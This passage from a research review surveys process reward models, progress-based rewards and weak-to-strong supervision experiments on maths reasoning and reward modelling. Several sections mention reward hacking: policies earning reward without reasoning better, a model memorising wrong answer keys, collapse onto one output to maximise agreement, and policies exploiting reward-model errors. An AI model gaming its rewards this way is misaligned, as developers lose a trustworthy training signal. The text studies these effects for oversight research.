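The experiments used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on MATH. For each policy, Setlur and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter verifier on more than 300,000 prefixes, with 20 rollouts per prefix. They found it best to focus on failed solutions that had started well and to label prefixes up to the first step from which every rollout failed. They calculated values for a best-of-$K$ prover by putting the policy's estimated values into the formula above, which required no further rollouts.

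Beam search with PAVs and a best-of-4 prover was 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate than using an ORM to pick among complete solutions. It matched the accuracy the ORM reached with 128 solutions while using 1.5 to 5 times less compute, according to the main results, although the figure is 5 to 10 times in one passage. This comparison changes both the reward and the search method. With beam search for both rewards, PAVs were still about eight times as compute-efficient as the policy's value alone, so progress seems to account for a good part of the benefit.

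The results for different provers broadly fit the argument about strength. For the 2-billion-parameter policy, best-of-4 was the best of five values of $K$ from 2 to 32, at every beam size. The team also used the three models as provers for one another:

| Policy | Best prover |
|---|---|
| 2B | 9B |
| 9B | 27B |
| 27B | 9B |

Only the largest policy did best with a weaker prover. The smaller policies did best with a prover one size up, so these results support matching the prover to the policy more than they support using weak provers in general. There is also some doubt about how strong the best-performing provers were, because the October 2024 version describes them as the plain models, while the conference version describes them as best-of-4 versions of those models.

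### Reinforcement learning with a weak prover

The evidence for weak provers is stronger in reinforcement learning. The team first trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter policies on their own correct solutions. Adding PAV rewards then raised final accuracy over outcome rewards alone by about 7 points for the smaller policy and 6 to 7 points for the larger. With PAVs, the smaller policy reached the accuracy of outcome-only training in a sixth of the iterations, and the larger in a fifth. For each policy, three runs with PAVs had accuracies within 0.3 points of one another, so the improvement probably isn't due to a lucky run.

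Setlur and colleagues tried the 2- and 9-billion-parameter fine-tuned models as provers, and the smaller one worked better for both policies. It was far weaker than the larger policy from the start, and it was an earlier version of the smaller policy, which soon surpassed it. So an outdated copy of a policy can apparently be a useful prover, even though measuring progress with the current policy adds nothing. But comparing two provers can't show which strength is best, and the team had no automatic way to choose a new prover as the policy improved.

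They also tried to make the stronger prover more useful by giving it more credit for solutions that needed fewer further steps. A helpful step should then count as progress even if the prover would have succeeded without it. When they trained the smaller policy, this version still did worse than the plain 2-billion-parameter prover. Their explanation is that a strong prover tends to use its own solution regardless of the policy's earlier steps, so it needs about as many steps from a good prefix as from a bad one.

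PAVs reduced compute by less than the sixfold reduction in iterations. The team scored each prefix separately, so scoring took about ten times as much compute as with an ORM. To reach the same accuracy, the smaller policy needed about $2.5\times10^{18}$ operations with PAVs and $5.9\times10^{18}$ with outcome rewards, or about 2.4 times as many. Training the verifier also takes roughly ten times as much compute as training an ORM.

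PAVs also kept the policy's solutions more varied. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the policy trained on outcome rewards was less likely to find a correct answer than before reinforcement learning. The PAV-trained policy beat the outcome-trained one by more than 7 points at every number of attempts tested, up to 128. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to PAVs rewarding good steps in failed solutions, whereas an outcome reward penalises those steps along with the mistakes.

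### Should the prover be able to overrule the checker?

Later researchers still reward good work in failed solutions, but some distrust using step scores directly as rewards. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) count the work on PAVs among methods whose rewards they consider often highly biased and hard to interpret. They use a PRM only to find the first wrong step in a failed solution, then reward the part before it. Among 3,000 failed solutions, 88% began with at least one correct step, and the correct opening made up 34% of the solution on average.

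Liu and colleagues also tested whether these openings were useful. On 8 of 30 competition problems, their model failed in all 32 attempts but later succeeded from at least one correct opening taken from those failures. They sampled 32 continuations from each opening, up to 1,024 per problem, so some of the successes may come from the extra tries. Their training method beat outcome rewards and two earlier ways of using a PRM, but unlike PAVs, those two combine the step scores into one reward per solution. The method also gives a correct restatement the same credit as a correct step that makes progress, whereas PAVs were designed to distinguish the two.

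Other methods limit how step scores can affect training. *VeriGate* (2026) uses a PRM's step rewards only when every sampled answer to a problem is wrong. *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (2026) uses step scores to change how strongly training reinforces or discourages each step, but the final outcome still determines which of the two happens. A bad step score can then do less damage, but a good step in a failed solution can at best receive a smaller penalty, whereas a PAV can reward it.

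## What goes wrong when a weak model's judgements train a stronger one?

In weak-to-strong training, nothing corrects the weak supervisor's judgements, so its mistakes end up in the stronger model's training data. When a weak model is used as a prover instead, an answer checker marks its attempts.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this set-up at OpenAI. Developers train assistants such as ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of replies, and the team wanted to find out what happens when people can no longer tell good replies from bad ones. A small model plays the human's part in an experiment with three steps:

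1. A small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, trains on true labels.
2. The supervisor labels new examples, and a larger pretrained model, the strong learner, trains on those labels.
3. Another copy of the larger model trains on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{weakly trained}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak supervisor}}.$$

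If the supervisor scores 60%, the weakly trained learner 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is $10/20=50\%$. The PGR is 0% if the learner only matches its supervisor and 100% if it does as well as it would have with true labels.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. The stronger model outperformed its weaker supervisor in almost every pairing, but the margin varied widely.

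| Task | PGR | With a larger learner |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest learners | Rises |
| Choosing the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Falls |
| Predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Stays low |

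The team lists the poor results on the last task, reward modelling, as an open question. One clue is that PGR rose by 10 to 20 points when the learner first trained on the text of the conversations and replies, without the preferences. The ceiling model had the same extra training, so a better starting point alone doesn't explain the gain. Perhaps pretraining gives a model a fairly clear idea of whether a review is positive, for example, but not of what ChatGPT's raters like. Weak labels would then have less existing knowledge to draw out. But some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the extra text may also have helped by showing the learner better answers.

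### Learning the supervisor's mistakes

A learner that fitted unlimited weak labels perfectly would reproduce its supervisor exactly and have a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues saw learners move in that direction when the supervisor was much smaller than the learner. The learner's accuracy on true labels often rose at first and then fell, well before the end of its first pass through the training data. It can't have been memorising repeated examples, so it was probably learning regularities in the supervisor's errors.

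Stopping training at the best point would have raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 5 points in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that point required true labels. Choosing the stopping point with weak labels gained only about 5 of the 15 points. The strong models also agreed with their weak supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some errors, though larger models copied fewer.

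The team's main remedy was an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the learner for trusting its own predictions. In a simplified version for a yes-or-no question, let $p$ be the learner's probability of "yes", $w$ the weak label and $\hat c$ the learner's own answer, which is 1 if $p>0.5$ and 0 otherwise. The loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(w,p)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat c,p),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, the same loss that trains a PRM on step labels. This is equivalent to training on the blended label $(1-\alpha)w+\alpha\hat c$. Suppose $\alpha=0.75$, the weak label is 0 and the learner's probability is 0.8. The blended label is 0.75, so the learner hardly changes its mind, whereas the weak label alone would pull it towards 0.

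This loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor trained the largest learner. It was slightly worse than plain training for small learners, and it failed on some datasets. The loss lets the learner keep its answer whether or not that answer is right, so it can help only if the learner already tends to be right when it disagrees with the supervisor.

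Another experiment suggests that strong models learn more from weak labels than their answers show. On some of the language tasks, the team used true labels to train a linear classifier on the largest model's frozen activations, which gave 72% accuracy. When the model had first been trained on weak labels, the same procedure gave 78%, compared with 82% for training the whole model on true labels. So the weak labels, despite their errors, had made the correct distinction easier to extract from the model's activations.

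### When is overfitting harmless?

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a case simple enough for proofs. Each example contains noise and two pieces of information about its label, each of which may be easy or hard to learn. The weak supervisor is a linear network that can learn only the easy kind, while the strong learner can learn both kinds.

As an analogy, suppose a judge detects arithmetic slips but not invalid arguments. It correctly rejects a step that has both faults, and a stronger learner can learn from such steps to recognize invalid arguments. When the invalid argument is the only fault, the judge has to guess. In the theory, the supervisor is right only half the time on examples that contain only hard information. If these make up a share $p_h$ of the data, its overall error is about $p_h/2$.

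With relatively few weakly labelled examples, the learner memorises all of them, including the wrong labels. This turns out to be harmless if the quantity

$$\frac{n\,p_b^2\,\lVert\nu\rVert^4}{\sigma^4 d}$$

is above a certain constant. Here $n$ is the number of examples, $p_b$ the share with both kinds of information, $\lVert\nu\rVert$ the strength of the hard kind, $\sigma$ the noise level and $d$ the number of dimensions. Below another constant, the learner's error is at least $0.12\,p_h$, so it keeps a fixed fraction of its supervisor's weakness.

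With many examples, the learner early in training predicts the true label of every training example, even those the supervisor mislabelled. In simulations, the learner then fitted the wrong labels as training continued, and its accuracy fell. Oh and colleagues haven't proved this later decline. Their simulated supervisor was 85.1% accurate. With 75 examples, the learner ended up close to that accuracy. With 2,000 it did better, and with 20,000 it became almost perfect before getting worse.

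They also tried the idea on altered images of handwritten digits, where the learner outscored its supervisor by 2.4 points with 1,000 examples and by 0.7 with 2,500. The results varied by more than a point between runs, so this is only weak evidence that the lead shrinks with more examples. Still, the theory and Burns and colleagues' curves both imply that collecting more weak labels isn't enough if training continues until the learner fits them all.

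### The most accurate supervisor may not be the best

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that choosing the most accurate of several possible supervisors can be a mistake. In their main case, the learner trains only a linear layer on top of fixed internal features, using squared error. It can reproduce some patterns in the supervisor's labels and filters out the rest.

Let $e_{\text{in}}$ be the part of the supervisor's error that the learner can reproduce and $e_{\text{out}}$ the part it can't. If $A$ is the error that the learner would have with true labels, then

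$$\text{supervisor's error}=\lVert e_{\text{in}}\rVert^2+\lVert e_{\text{out}}\rVert^2,\qquad
\text{learner's error}=A+\lVert e_{\text{in}}\rVert^2.$$

If $A=0.5$, a supervisor with a reproducible error of 1 and an irreproducible error of 9 has a total error of 10, but its learner's error is only 1.5. A supervisor with a reproducible error of 4 and no other error has a much lower total error, but its learner's error is higher, at 4.5. A judge that reliably favours long solutions might therefore do more damage than a less accurate judge with erratic mistakes, because a learner can easily pick up a preference for length. In Burns and colleagues' first experiments with artificial errors, learners also did better when the errors were harder to imitate.

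Unlabelled data can't always show which supervisor to use. In one of Li and Cai's examples, $u$, $z$ and $v$ are independent coin flips worth 1 or −1, and the learner can represent $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. One supervisor's labels are $2u+z+v$, so its learner predicts $2u+z$. The truth could be either of two opposites:

| True label | Supervisor's error | Learner's error |
|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac12u+v$ | 3.25 | 4.25 |
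| $-\tfrac12u-v$ | 11.25 | 8.25 |

Training on this supervisor's labels hurts in one case and helps in the other, even though the inputs, weak labels and learner's predictions are identical in both. Comparing the supervisor with another one, whose labels are $-2u+z-v$, doesn't distinguish the two cases either, so some true labels are needed.

The number of trusted examples required depends on the differences between the candidate learners that the unlabelled data leave unresolved. With $m$ supervisors, these differences span at most $m-1$ directions, however many features the learner has, so a fairly small trusted set might be enough to choose between a few supervisors. The exact results don't cover ordinary fine-tuning of a language model, which changes the features themselves.

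### Does the improvement survive on new data?

A reward model has to score text unlike its training examples, especially as the policy it is training changes. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how well reward models trained on a weaker model's labels perform on new data. They used six datasets of preferences between chatbot replies, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, and split each training set in two. They trained a Llama or Qwen model with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on the original labels in one half, then used its labels for the other half to train an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. They tested each larger model on held-out data from its own dataset and on the other two datasets in the same category.

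These are some of the results for plain training on weak labels, in percentage points of accuracy above the supervisor on the same test:

| Learner and training data | Same dataset | Unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, UltraFeedback | +1.7 | +5.8 and +0.6 |
| Llama, Anthropic Harmless | +3.1 | +2.0 and 0.0 |
| Qwen, Anthropic Helpful | +0.5 | +5.6 and +5.2 |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | −3.1 | +0.2 and 0.0 |

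The gain on the familiar dataset was clearly a poor predictor of the gain on unseen datasets. But the learners did better than their supervisors in 22 of the 24 tests on unseen datasets, so the paper's title suggests a more general failure than its results show.

Learners were on average 1.0 point below the ceiling on familiar data and 6.4 points below it on unseen data. Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 of the 6.4 points to the weak labels. The other 5.2 points would remain even if the learner had trained on the original labels from the same single dataset. Part of this remaining gap may not be error, because the datasets had different annotators who were looking for different things.

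PGR is also unstable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. In the same study, the ceiling for Qwen on one harmlessness dataset was less than 0.1 points above the supervisor, so a learner that gained 0.8 points had a PGR of about 1,000%.

Le and colleagues' remedy, ANCHOR, keeps the learner close to its pretrained state by penalizing the squared distance between its internal activations on each reply and those of a frozen copy of the original model. On unseen data, this cut the loss caused by weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23. For the Llama learner trained on HelpSteer3, ANCHOR raised the gain on Anthropic Helpful from 1.5 to 8.2 points, while early stopping raised it to 3.8. ANCHOR didn't help everywhere, since the corresponding Qwen learner did 2.6 points worse than its supervisor on Anthropic Helpful.

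The confidence loss gave mixed results here. For the Llama learner on HelpSteer3, it turned a gain of 1.7 points on familiar data into a drop of 2.1, but raised the gains on both unseen datasets to about 8 points. It succeeded on Burns and colleagues' language tasks, but evidently isn't a dependable method for reward models.

### Choosing which weak labels to keep

A developer can discard labels that are probably wrong instead of changing how the learner trains. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network that takes a weak supervisor's internal activations at the end of an answer and predicts whether the answer is correct. The network learns from a dataset with known answers, such as MATH, and then scores the supervisor's answers to a different set of problems. The strong learner trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

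The team measures improvement from the learner's accuracy before training rather than using PGR, because PGR can give a high score to a learner that hasn't been trained. On general knowledge, the 0.6-billion-parameter supervisor had an accuracy of 52.6%, while the 14-billion-parameter learner scored 79.4% before training and 87.0% after training on true labels. By the PGR formula, the untrained learner would already have closed 78% of the gap.

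| Task and learner | Untrained | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| AIME mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

On the mathematics problems, where a 1.7-billion-parameter model supplied the labels, the unfiltered labels gave most of the benefit, and the filter added only 0.6 points.

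The chess result looks stranger because selected weak labels beat true ones. This happened mainly because the filter chose better puzzles to train on, while the learner with true labels in the table had trained on other puzzles. When the team kept the selected puzzles but replaced the weak labels with the dataset's official moves, the learner scored 43.6%, almost the same as with the weak labels. About 95% of the selected weak labels matched the official moves, and a chess engine often rated the rest as better than the official moves.

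Filtering also helped when models were trained in a chain, with each learner supervising the next. Burns and colleagues had found that such chains helped in chess but hardly at all on language tasks, and not in reward modelling. In Uzunoğlu and colleagues' chess experiments, the 14-billion-parameter model reached 39.1% in a chain without filtering and 48.2% with it. Results were weaker for the OLMo family, whose largest learner reached 41.5% with filtered labels but 54.5% with true ones. The filter also became less reliable when the form of the task changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. The team tested it only on final answers, not reasoning steps.

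### Agreement as a guide to step labels

*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) selects labels for a PRM in biology. The questions cover, for example, whether suppressing one gene changes another's activity in a given cell type. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 351,000 solutions. A 32-billion-parameter judge labelled each step under three different prompts, and smaller models labelled it with rollouts. The majority verdict became the label.

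Chan and colleagues then rate each label's reliability in two ways. Self-consensus is 1 minus the variance of the separate verdicts. If five of six verdicts are "correct", it is $1-\tfrac56\cdot\tfrac16\approx0.86$, and if they split three to three, it is 0.75. Neighbourhood consensus is the average self-consensus of the 20 most similar steps in other solutions. The labellers can therefore disagree about a step but mostly agree about the steps similar to it.

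The method chooses training solutions by balancing the four combinations of high and low consensus. When the PRM was trained on 100,000 solutions chosen this way, Best-of-8 selection had an F1 score of about 64.5% on a cell type the PRM had not seen, compared with 64.0% when it was trained on all 351,000 solutions and 55.6% for a majority vote. Training only on labels with both kinds of consensus, about 62% of the total, also gave a score close to 64%. The advantage of selecting solutions depended on the policy, though. When a specialised biology model wrote the solutions, the full set gave 70.6%, compared with 68.4% and 69.7% for two selected sets.

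The supervision here is weak because the labels are noisy, not because a weaker model supervises a stronger one. The judge is eight times as large as the PRM, and the labellers also had the correct final answers. Both consensus scores measure agreement, so if all the labellers made the same mistake, the wrong label would look perfectly reliable. The main tests count correct final answers, so they can't show how often the labellers made the same mistake about a step.

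### Weak rewards in reinforcement learning

A policy can also exploit weak labels by learning to earn reward without reasoning better. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models trained by reinforcement learning on very few problems, with wrong answer keys, or with no answer key.

They first looked at reward saturation, the point at which the training reward first comes within 1% of its maximum. These are the results of training on just eight mathematics problems:

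| Model | Training steps to saturation | Gain on 500 MATH problems by then |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points |

Llama earned the maximum reward soonest and improved least. However, the Llama model had already been trained to follow instructions and the Qwen models had not, so some of Qwen's gain may come from learning to present answers properly. Earning the maximum reward sooner also didn't always mean improving less, since the Qwen model that reached it sooner gained slightly more on this test.

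For the noisy condition, the team replaced some correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science when 70% of the answers were wrong, while Llama's results worsened once 50% were wrong. Llama's training reward on mathematics was nearly the same however many answers were wrong, which suggests that Llama was memorising the answers. With no answer key, the team rewarded answers that matched the model's majority vote. This worked only for the mathematics-specialised Qwen model. Another Qwen model improved on science at first but collapsed after about 500 steps as it settled on a single output, which maximised agreement.

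Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how faithful the reasoning is, meaning whether the written steps support the final answer, as judged by a language model. On mathematics, Llama wrote more varied solutions than Qwen, but its correct answers more often came with reasoning that didn't justify them. On science and graph problems, the share of faithful solutions didn't separate the models well, so the team had to measure the variety of the faithful solutions instead.

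They then tried to repair a 3-billion-parameter Llama model before reinforcement learning. After further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematics and then training on 43,500 written-out solutions, the model improved in all three conditions. Training on the same problems with the reasoning removed mostly failed. This is good evidence that preparation matters, although such training changes more than faithfulness. The wrong answers in these experiments also came from the model being trained, and a separate supervisor's errors might be easier or harder to learn.

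Another way to avoid bad labels on hard problems is to use reliable labels on easy ones, which Burns and colleagues called easy-to-hard generalisation. Zhiqing Sun and colleagues applied this to reasoning in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024). They trained reward models on the easier MATH problems and used them to score solutions to harder ones. The reward models were still useful on the harder problems, both for choosing solutions and for reinforcement learning. People only need to judge the easier work correctly, but it is unclear how much harder the problems can get before the reward model stops working.

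### Do these experiments resemble human oversight?

The optimistic view is that a capable model can already do much of what its supervisor's labels are meant to teach, so the labels only have to indicate which task to perform, and they can do so even when many are wrong. Encouragingly, larger models copied fewer errors, and fairly simple changes to training or data selection often helped.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may overstate how well humans could supervise more capable systems. First, language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so a future model may easily predict and imitate human judges' mistakes. The strong models in their experiments had no comparable practice at imitating small language models. Second, the pretraining data contained human-level work on many of the test tasks. Knowledge beyond the human level might be harder to draw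 out, because the model would not have seen people express it.

The team partly addressed this second concern with image models. An older network, AlexNet, supervised a stronger one that had learned from images without class labels, and the stronger network still did much better than AlexNet. This shows a learner doesn't need to have seen the labels during pretraining, but classifying images is a task people can already do well. Burns and colleagues also suggest having schoolchildren supervise current models, which would at least replace a small model's errors with human ones.

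Accuracy on a fixed set of examples also can't show how well a reward model works once a policy learns to exploit its mistakes, which may be rare in any test set. Burns and colleagues didn't train policies on their reward models. Le and colleagues only used theirs to choose the best of four replies, which optimizes against a reward model far less than reinforcement learning does.

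## How is a prefix scored by the help it gives to small models?

The Prefix Utility Model (PUM), a reward model that Zhou and colleagues published in June 2026, learns from small models' checked attempts at problems instead of their judgements. Six small models attempt a problem with and without a prefix, and PUM learns from their results to predict which of two prefixes helps more. After training, PUM scores a prefix using only the problem and the prefix, without the small models or the correct answer.

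### What gain measures

Let $q_s(x,p)$ be the probability that student $s$ solves problem $x$ when it continues from prefix $p$, and $q_s(x,\varnothing)$ its probability of solving the problem unaided. The gain is

$$g_s(x,p)=q_s(x,p)-q_s(x,\varnothing).$$

A negative gain means the student would do better without the prefix. Suppose a student succeeds 90% of the time after a prefix. The gain is 0.80 if the student succeeds 10% of the time without the prefix, but only 0.05 if it succeeds 85% of the time without it.

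Gain is closely related to the progress that Setlur and colleagues reward. If $p_i$ is the prefix after step $i$ and $p_0$ is empty, then

$$g_s(x,p_t)=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\big[q_s(x,p_i)-q_s(x,p_{i-1})\big],$$

because the intermediate terms cancel. Gain is therefore the total progress since the start of the solution, with the student as the prover. Setlur and colleagues used one prover at a time, whereas PUM's training target combines the gains of six students.

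### Collecting the students' results

Seven openly available models with 1.8 to 14 billion parameters, from five developers, wrote 20,000 solutions to problems from the MATH training set. Some of these models write a long chain of thought before the solution, which Zhou and colleagues removed so that PUM couldn't use it to identify the writer. They then paired solutions to the same problem. Half of the pairs contained one right and one wrong solution from the same model, and the other half contained solutions from different models.

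The team cut each solution at 10, 20, 35, 50, 70 and 90% of its length, so a cut could fall in the middle of a step. The last cut comes before the final answer, so PUM can't just check that answer. The students were two Qwen3 models, InternLM2.5-1.8B-Chat, Phi-4-mini, Gemma-E2B and SmolLM3-3B, averaging about 2 billion parameters. Each generated eight rollouts from every prefix and eight from the problem alone. The prefix and its continuation shared a limit of 8,192 tokens, so a long prefix didn't raise the total length allowed.

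*Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen et al., 2026) suggests that a prefix can help a weaker model a good deal without giving the answer away. The researchers gave four weaker models growing portions of a stronger model's reasoning on AIME problems. When the weaker models had to answer at once, 94.5% of their first successes came only after the text had stated the answer. When they could continue reasoning, as PUM's students can, 88.1% came before that point. In 494 cases where a model needed the prefix and the answer hadn't yet appeared, about half the prefixes offered an approach, such as a useful equation or a split into cases, and about half offered intermediate results.

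Zhou and colleagues count 6.72 million rollouts for the labelling, assuming seven prefixes per solution, although they list only six cuts. They estimate that *Math-Shepherd* used 18.5 times as much computation. But *Math-Shepherd* also labelled about 22 times as many solutions, so PUM's method used roughly a fifth more computation per solution. It saves computation by labelling fewer solutions, which is an advantage only if the reward model can learn enough from them.

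### From gains to preferences

Some students' gains vary more than others', so a plain average would give those students more influence. To correct for this, the team took each student's mean gain $\mu_s$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$ over all the training prefixes and computed

$$z_s(x,p)=\frac{\hat g_s(x,p)-\mu_s}{\sigma_s},$$

where $\hat g_s$ is the gain estimated from rollouts. The average of $z_s$ over the six students is the prefix's estimated utility.

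The helpful and wrong opening steps for the equations $4x+3y=25$ and $7x+6y=49$ can serve as an example, with two students and invented solve rates.

| | Student 1 | Student 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct unaided | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Correct after the helpful step | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Correct after the wrong step | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Gain from the helpful step | +0.500 | +0.125 |
| Gain from the wrong step | −0.125 | −0.250 |
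| Difference in gain | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Standard deviation of the student's gains | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Normalised difference | 2.08 | 1.88 |

The average normalised difference between the helpful and wrong prefixes is about 1.98, so the helpful one is clearly preferred. A prefix that only restated the question and left both solve rates unchanged would score 1.15 below the helpful prefix and 0.83 above the wrong one.

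For two prefixes from the same problem, subtracting one's result from the other's cancels both the mean $\mu_s$ and the unaided solve rate. The unaided rate can therefore affect the comparison only through $\sigma_s$, so gain is more similar to plain value than its definition suggests.

Dividing by $\sigma_s$ also magnifies the noise from a student whose gains hardly vary. One extra correct rollout changes a solve rate by 0.125. If $\sigma_s$ were 0.05, perhaps because the student failed at almost everything, that rollout would change the student's normalised gain by 2.5.

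### Which prefixes does the method compare?

Zhou and colleagues turned the utilities into preferences between two prefixes for the same problem and trained PUM on those. They didn't train it on the utilities directly because utilities aren't comparable between problems, and small differences may be noise.

Some pairs are neighbouring cuts of one solution, such as its first 35% and its first 50%. These teach PUM how utility changes over a solution. Other pairs come from different solutions, and the two prefixes differ in token length by at most 5%, so PUM can't rank them by length. Six cuts give only five neighbouring pairs per solution, or 100,000 in total, so most of the 280,000 pairs in the final dataset must compare different solutions.

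A pair's label depends on its average normalised difference $\bar d$ and a margin

$$\epsilon=\max\!\Big(\epsilon_{\text{global}},\ \lambda\,\frac{0.125}{N}\Big).$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{global}}$ comes from the spread of differences over all candidate pairs, $N$ is the number of students with usable results and $\lambda$ is a constant. If $\bar d$ is larger than $\epsilon$ in either direction, the label favours the better prefix. If it is smaller, the pair counts as a tie unless too many students disagree about which prefix is better. Disagreement is the share of students on the minority side, so it is a third if four students favour one prefix and two favour the other. The team discarded near-ties with too much disagreement, which made up 3.7% of the candidate pairs.

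The term with $\lambda$ should keep a single rollout from deciding a label, but it is in different units from $\bar d$. One rollout enters the term as a change of 0.125 in solve rate, whereas $\bar d$ uses gains already divided by $\sigma_s$. For a student with $\sigma_s=0.3$, one rollout shifts $\bar d$ by $0.125/(0.3N)$. The term is as large as that shift only if $\lambda$ is at least 3.3, so protection against single-rollout labels may depend mostly on $\epsilon_{\text{global}}$.

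The method checks for disagreement among the students only when the average difference is small. If two students have normalised differences of +3 and the other four have −0.5, the average is about +0.67. If that exceeds the margin, the method labels the prefix as better even though four of the six students do worse with it than with the alternative.

### Training the scorer

PUM starts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter language model. The team kept its original weights fixed and trained small added matrices, together with a two-layer network that turns the model's internal state at the last token into a score $U(x,p)$. For prefixes $p_a$ and $p_b$, training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, a standard way to learn scores from comparisons:

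$$\mathcal{L}=-\big[t\log\sigma(\Delta)+(1-t)\log(1-\sigma(\Delta))\big],\qquad \Delta=U(x,p_a)-U(x,p_b).$$

Here $\sigma(\Delta)$ is the predicted probability that $p_a$ is better. The target $t$ is 1 if the label favours $p_a$, 0 if it favours $p_b$ and 0.5 for a tie. If PUM scores the helpful step in the example at 1.5 and the wrong one at −0.5, then $\Delta=2$ and the probability is 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if the label favours the helpful step, 1.13 for a tie and 2.13 if the label favours the wrong step. For ties, the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal.

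Adding the same number to the score of every prefix of a problem leaves this loss unchanged, so training can't determine how scores on one problem compare with scores on another. According to the model card, *PUM*, the scores are mainly meaningful for comparing prefixes of the same problem. A prefix that scores 1.5 on one problem isn't necessarily more useful than a prefix that scores 0.5 on another.

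The labels also don't record how large each difference was. A pair with an average difference of 1.98 has the same target as one that barely exceeds the margin. The loss doesn't require PUM to separate the first pair more widely, but PUM may still learn to, since such pairs are easier to tell apart and noise rarely reverses their labels.

### Do students agree about what helps?

Averaging over students makes sense only if they respond to prefixes similarly. Before training PUM, Zhou and colleagues sorted solutions by whether their final answers were correct and plotted each student's average normalised gain at the six cuts. For correct solutions, the average rose as the prefix got longer. For wrong solutions, it stayed near zero at first and then fell sharply, presumably because a longer prefix commits the student more firmly to the mistake. Most students' curves had the same shape.

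These averages are a poor guide to individual prefixes. *Hint Tuning* (2026) tested how a model's success changed as it saw more of a worked solution. For 68–75% of problems, the model sometimes failed with a longer hint where it had succeeded with a shorter one. A smoothly rising average can hide many such reversals, some of which may be noise.

Zhou and colleagues also ranked individual prefixes by gain for each student and correlated the rankings. Agreement was only moderate, and it was lower between students whose unaided solve rates were further apart. Noise must explain some of the disagreement. Suppose two students had identical true gains, with a standard deviation of 0.25 across prefixes, and each estimate had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2, which is plausible with eight rollouts. Their measured gains would have a correlation of only about 0.6. Equal noise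 wouldn't by itself make agreement fall as the gap in solve rates grows, but differences in room for improvement could, because a student that already solves a problem 90% of the time can gain at most 0.1.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that a prefix's utility has one component shared by all solvers, which they call intrinsic utility, and another that depends on the solver. A prefix that supplies a missing idea may help a weak solver greatly and a strong one hardly at all, while a compressed argument may help only the strong solver. The average of the normalised gains estimates the shared component, and their spread reflects both the solver-dependent component and rollout noise. "Intrinsic" is slightly misleading, because the average describes how a prefix affects these six small models and could change with a different group.

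Other experiments support the existence of a shared component, at least for averages over many prefixes. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave unfinished reasoning from 12 models to two weaker ones, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B. They ranked the 12 writers by how often each weaker model then reached the right answer, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.90. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but came eleventh when ranked this way, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding that it was a poor teacher for all five of their students. Individual prefixes are harder to rank than writers, since each writer's position combines results from many texts.

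The same prefix can help one solver and harm another. In *MathAdv* (2026), models wrote proofs in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check each step. Hints in ordinary English improved the results of two general-purpose DeepSeek models but substantially worsened those of two models specialised in formal proof. If a prefix greatly helped one kind of model and greatly harmed the other, its average utility could be near zero, which would describe neither kind.

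Differences in gain between solvers also don't always match their differences in ability. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested 15 models on math problems that all of them reliably solved. They interrupted each model's reasoning with a passage about a different problem, then let the model continue. Qwen3-1.7B still solved 98.4% of the problems, while AM-Thinking-32B, the most accurate of the 15 on ordinary math tests, solved only 33.4%. The gain from these misleading passages would be about −0.02 for the small model and −0.67 for the large one.

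Qwen3-1.7B is also one of PUM's students. If it recovers as easily from the mistakes in PUM's training solutions, its gains will barely differ between good and bad prefixes, and normalising them will magnify the noise. But an algebra slip may be harder to notice than a passage about another problem, so the mistakes in PUM's data may affect Qwen3-1.7B more.

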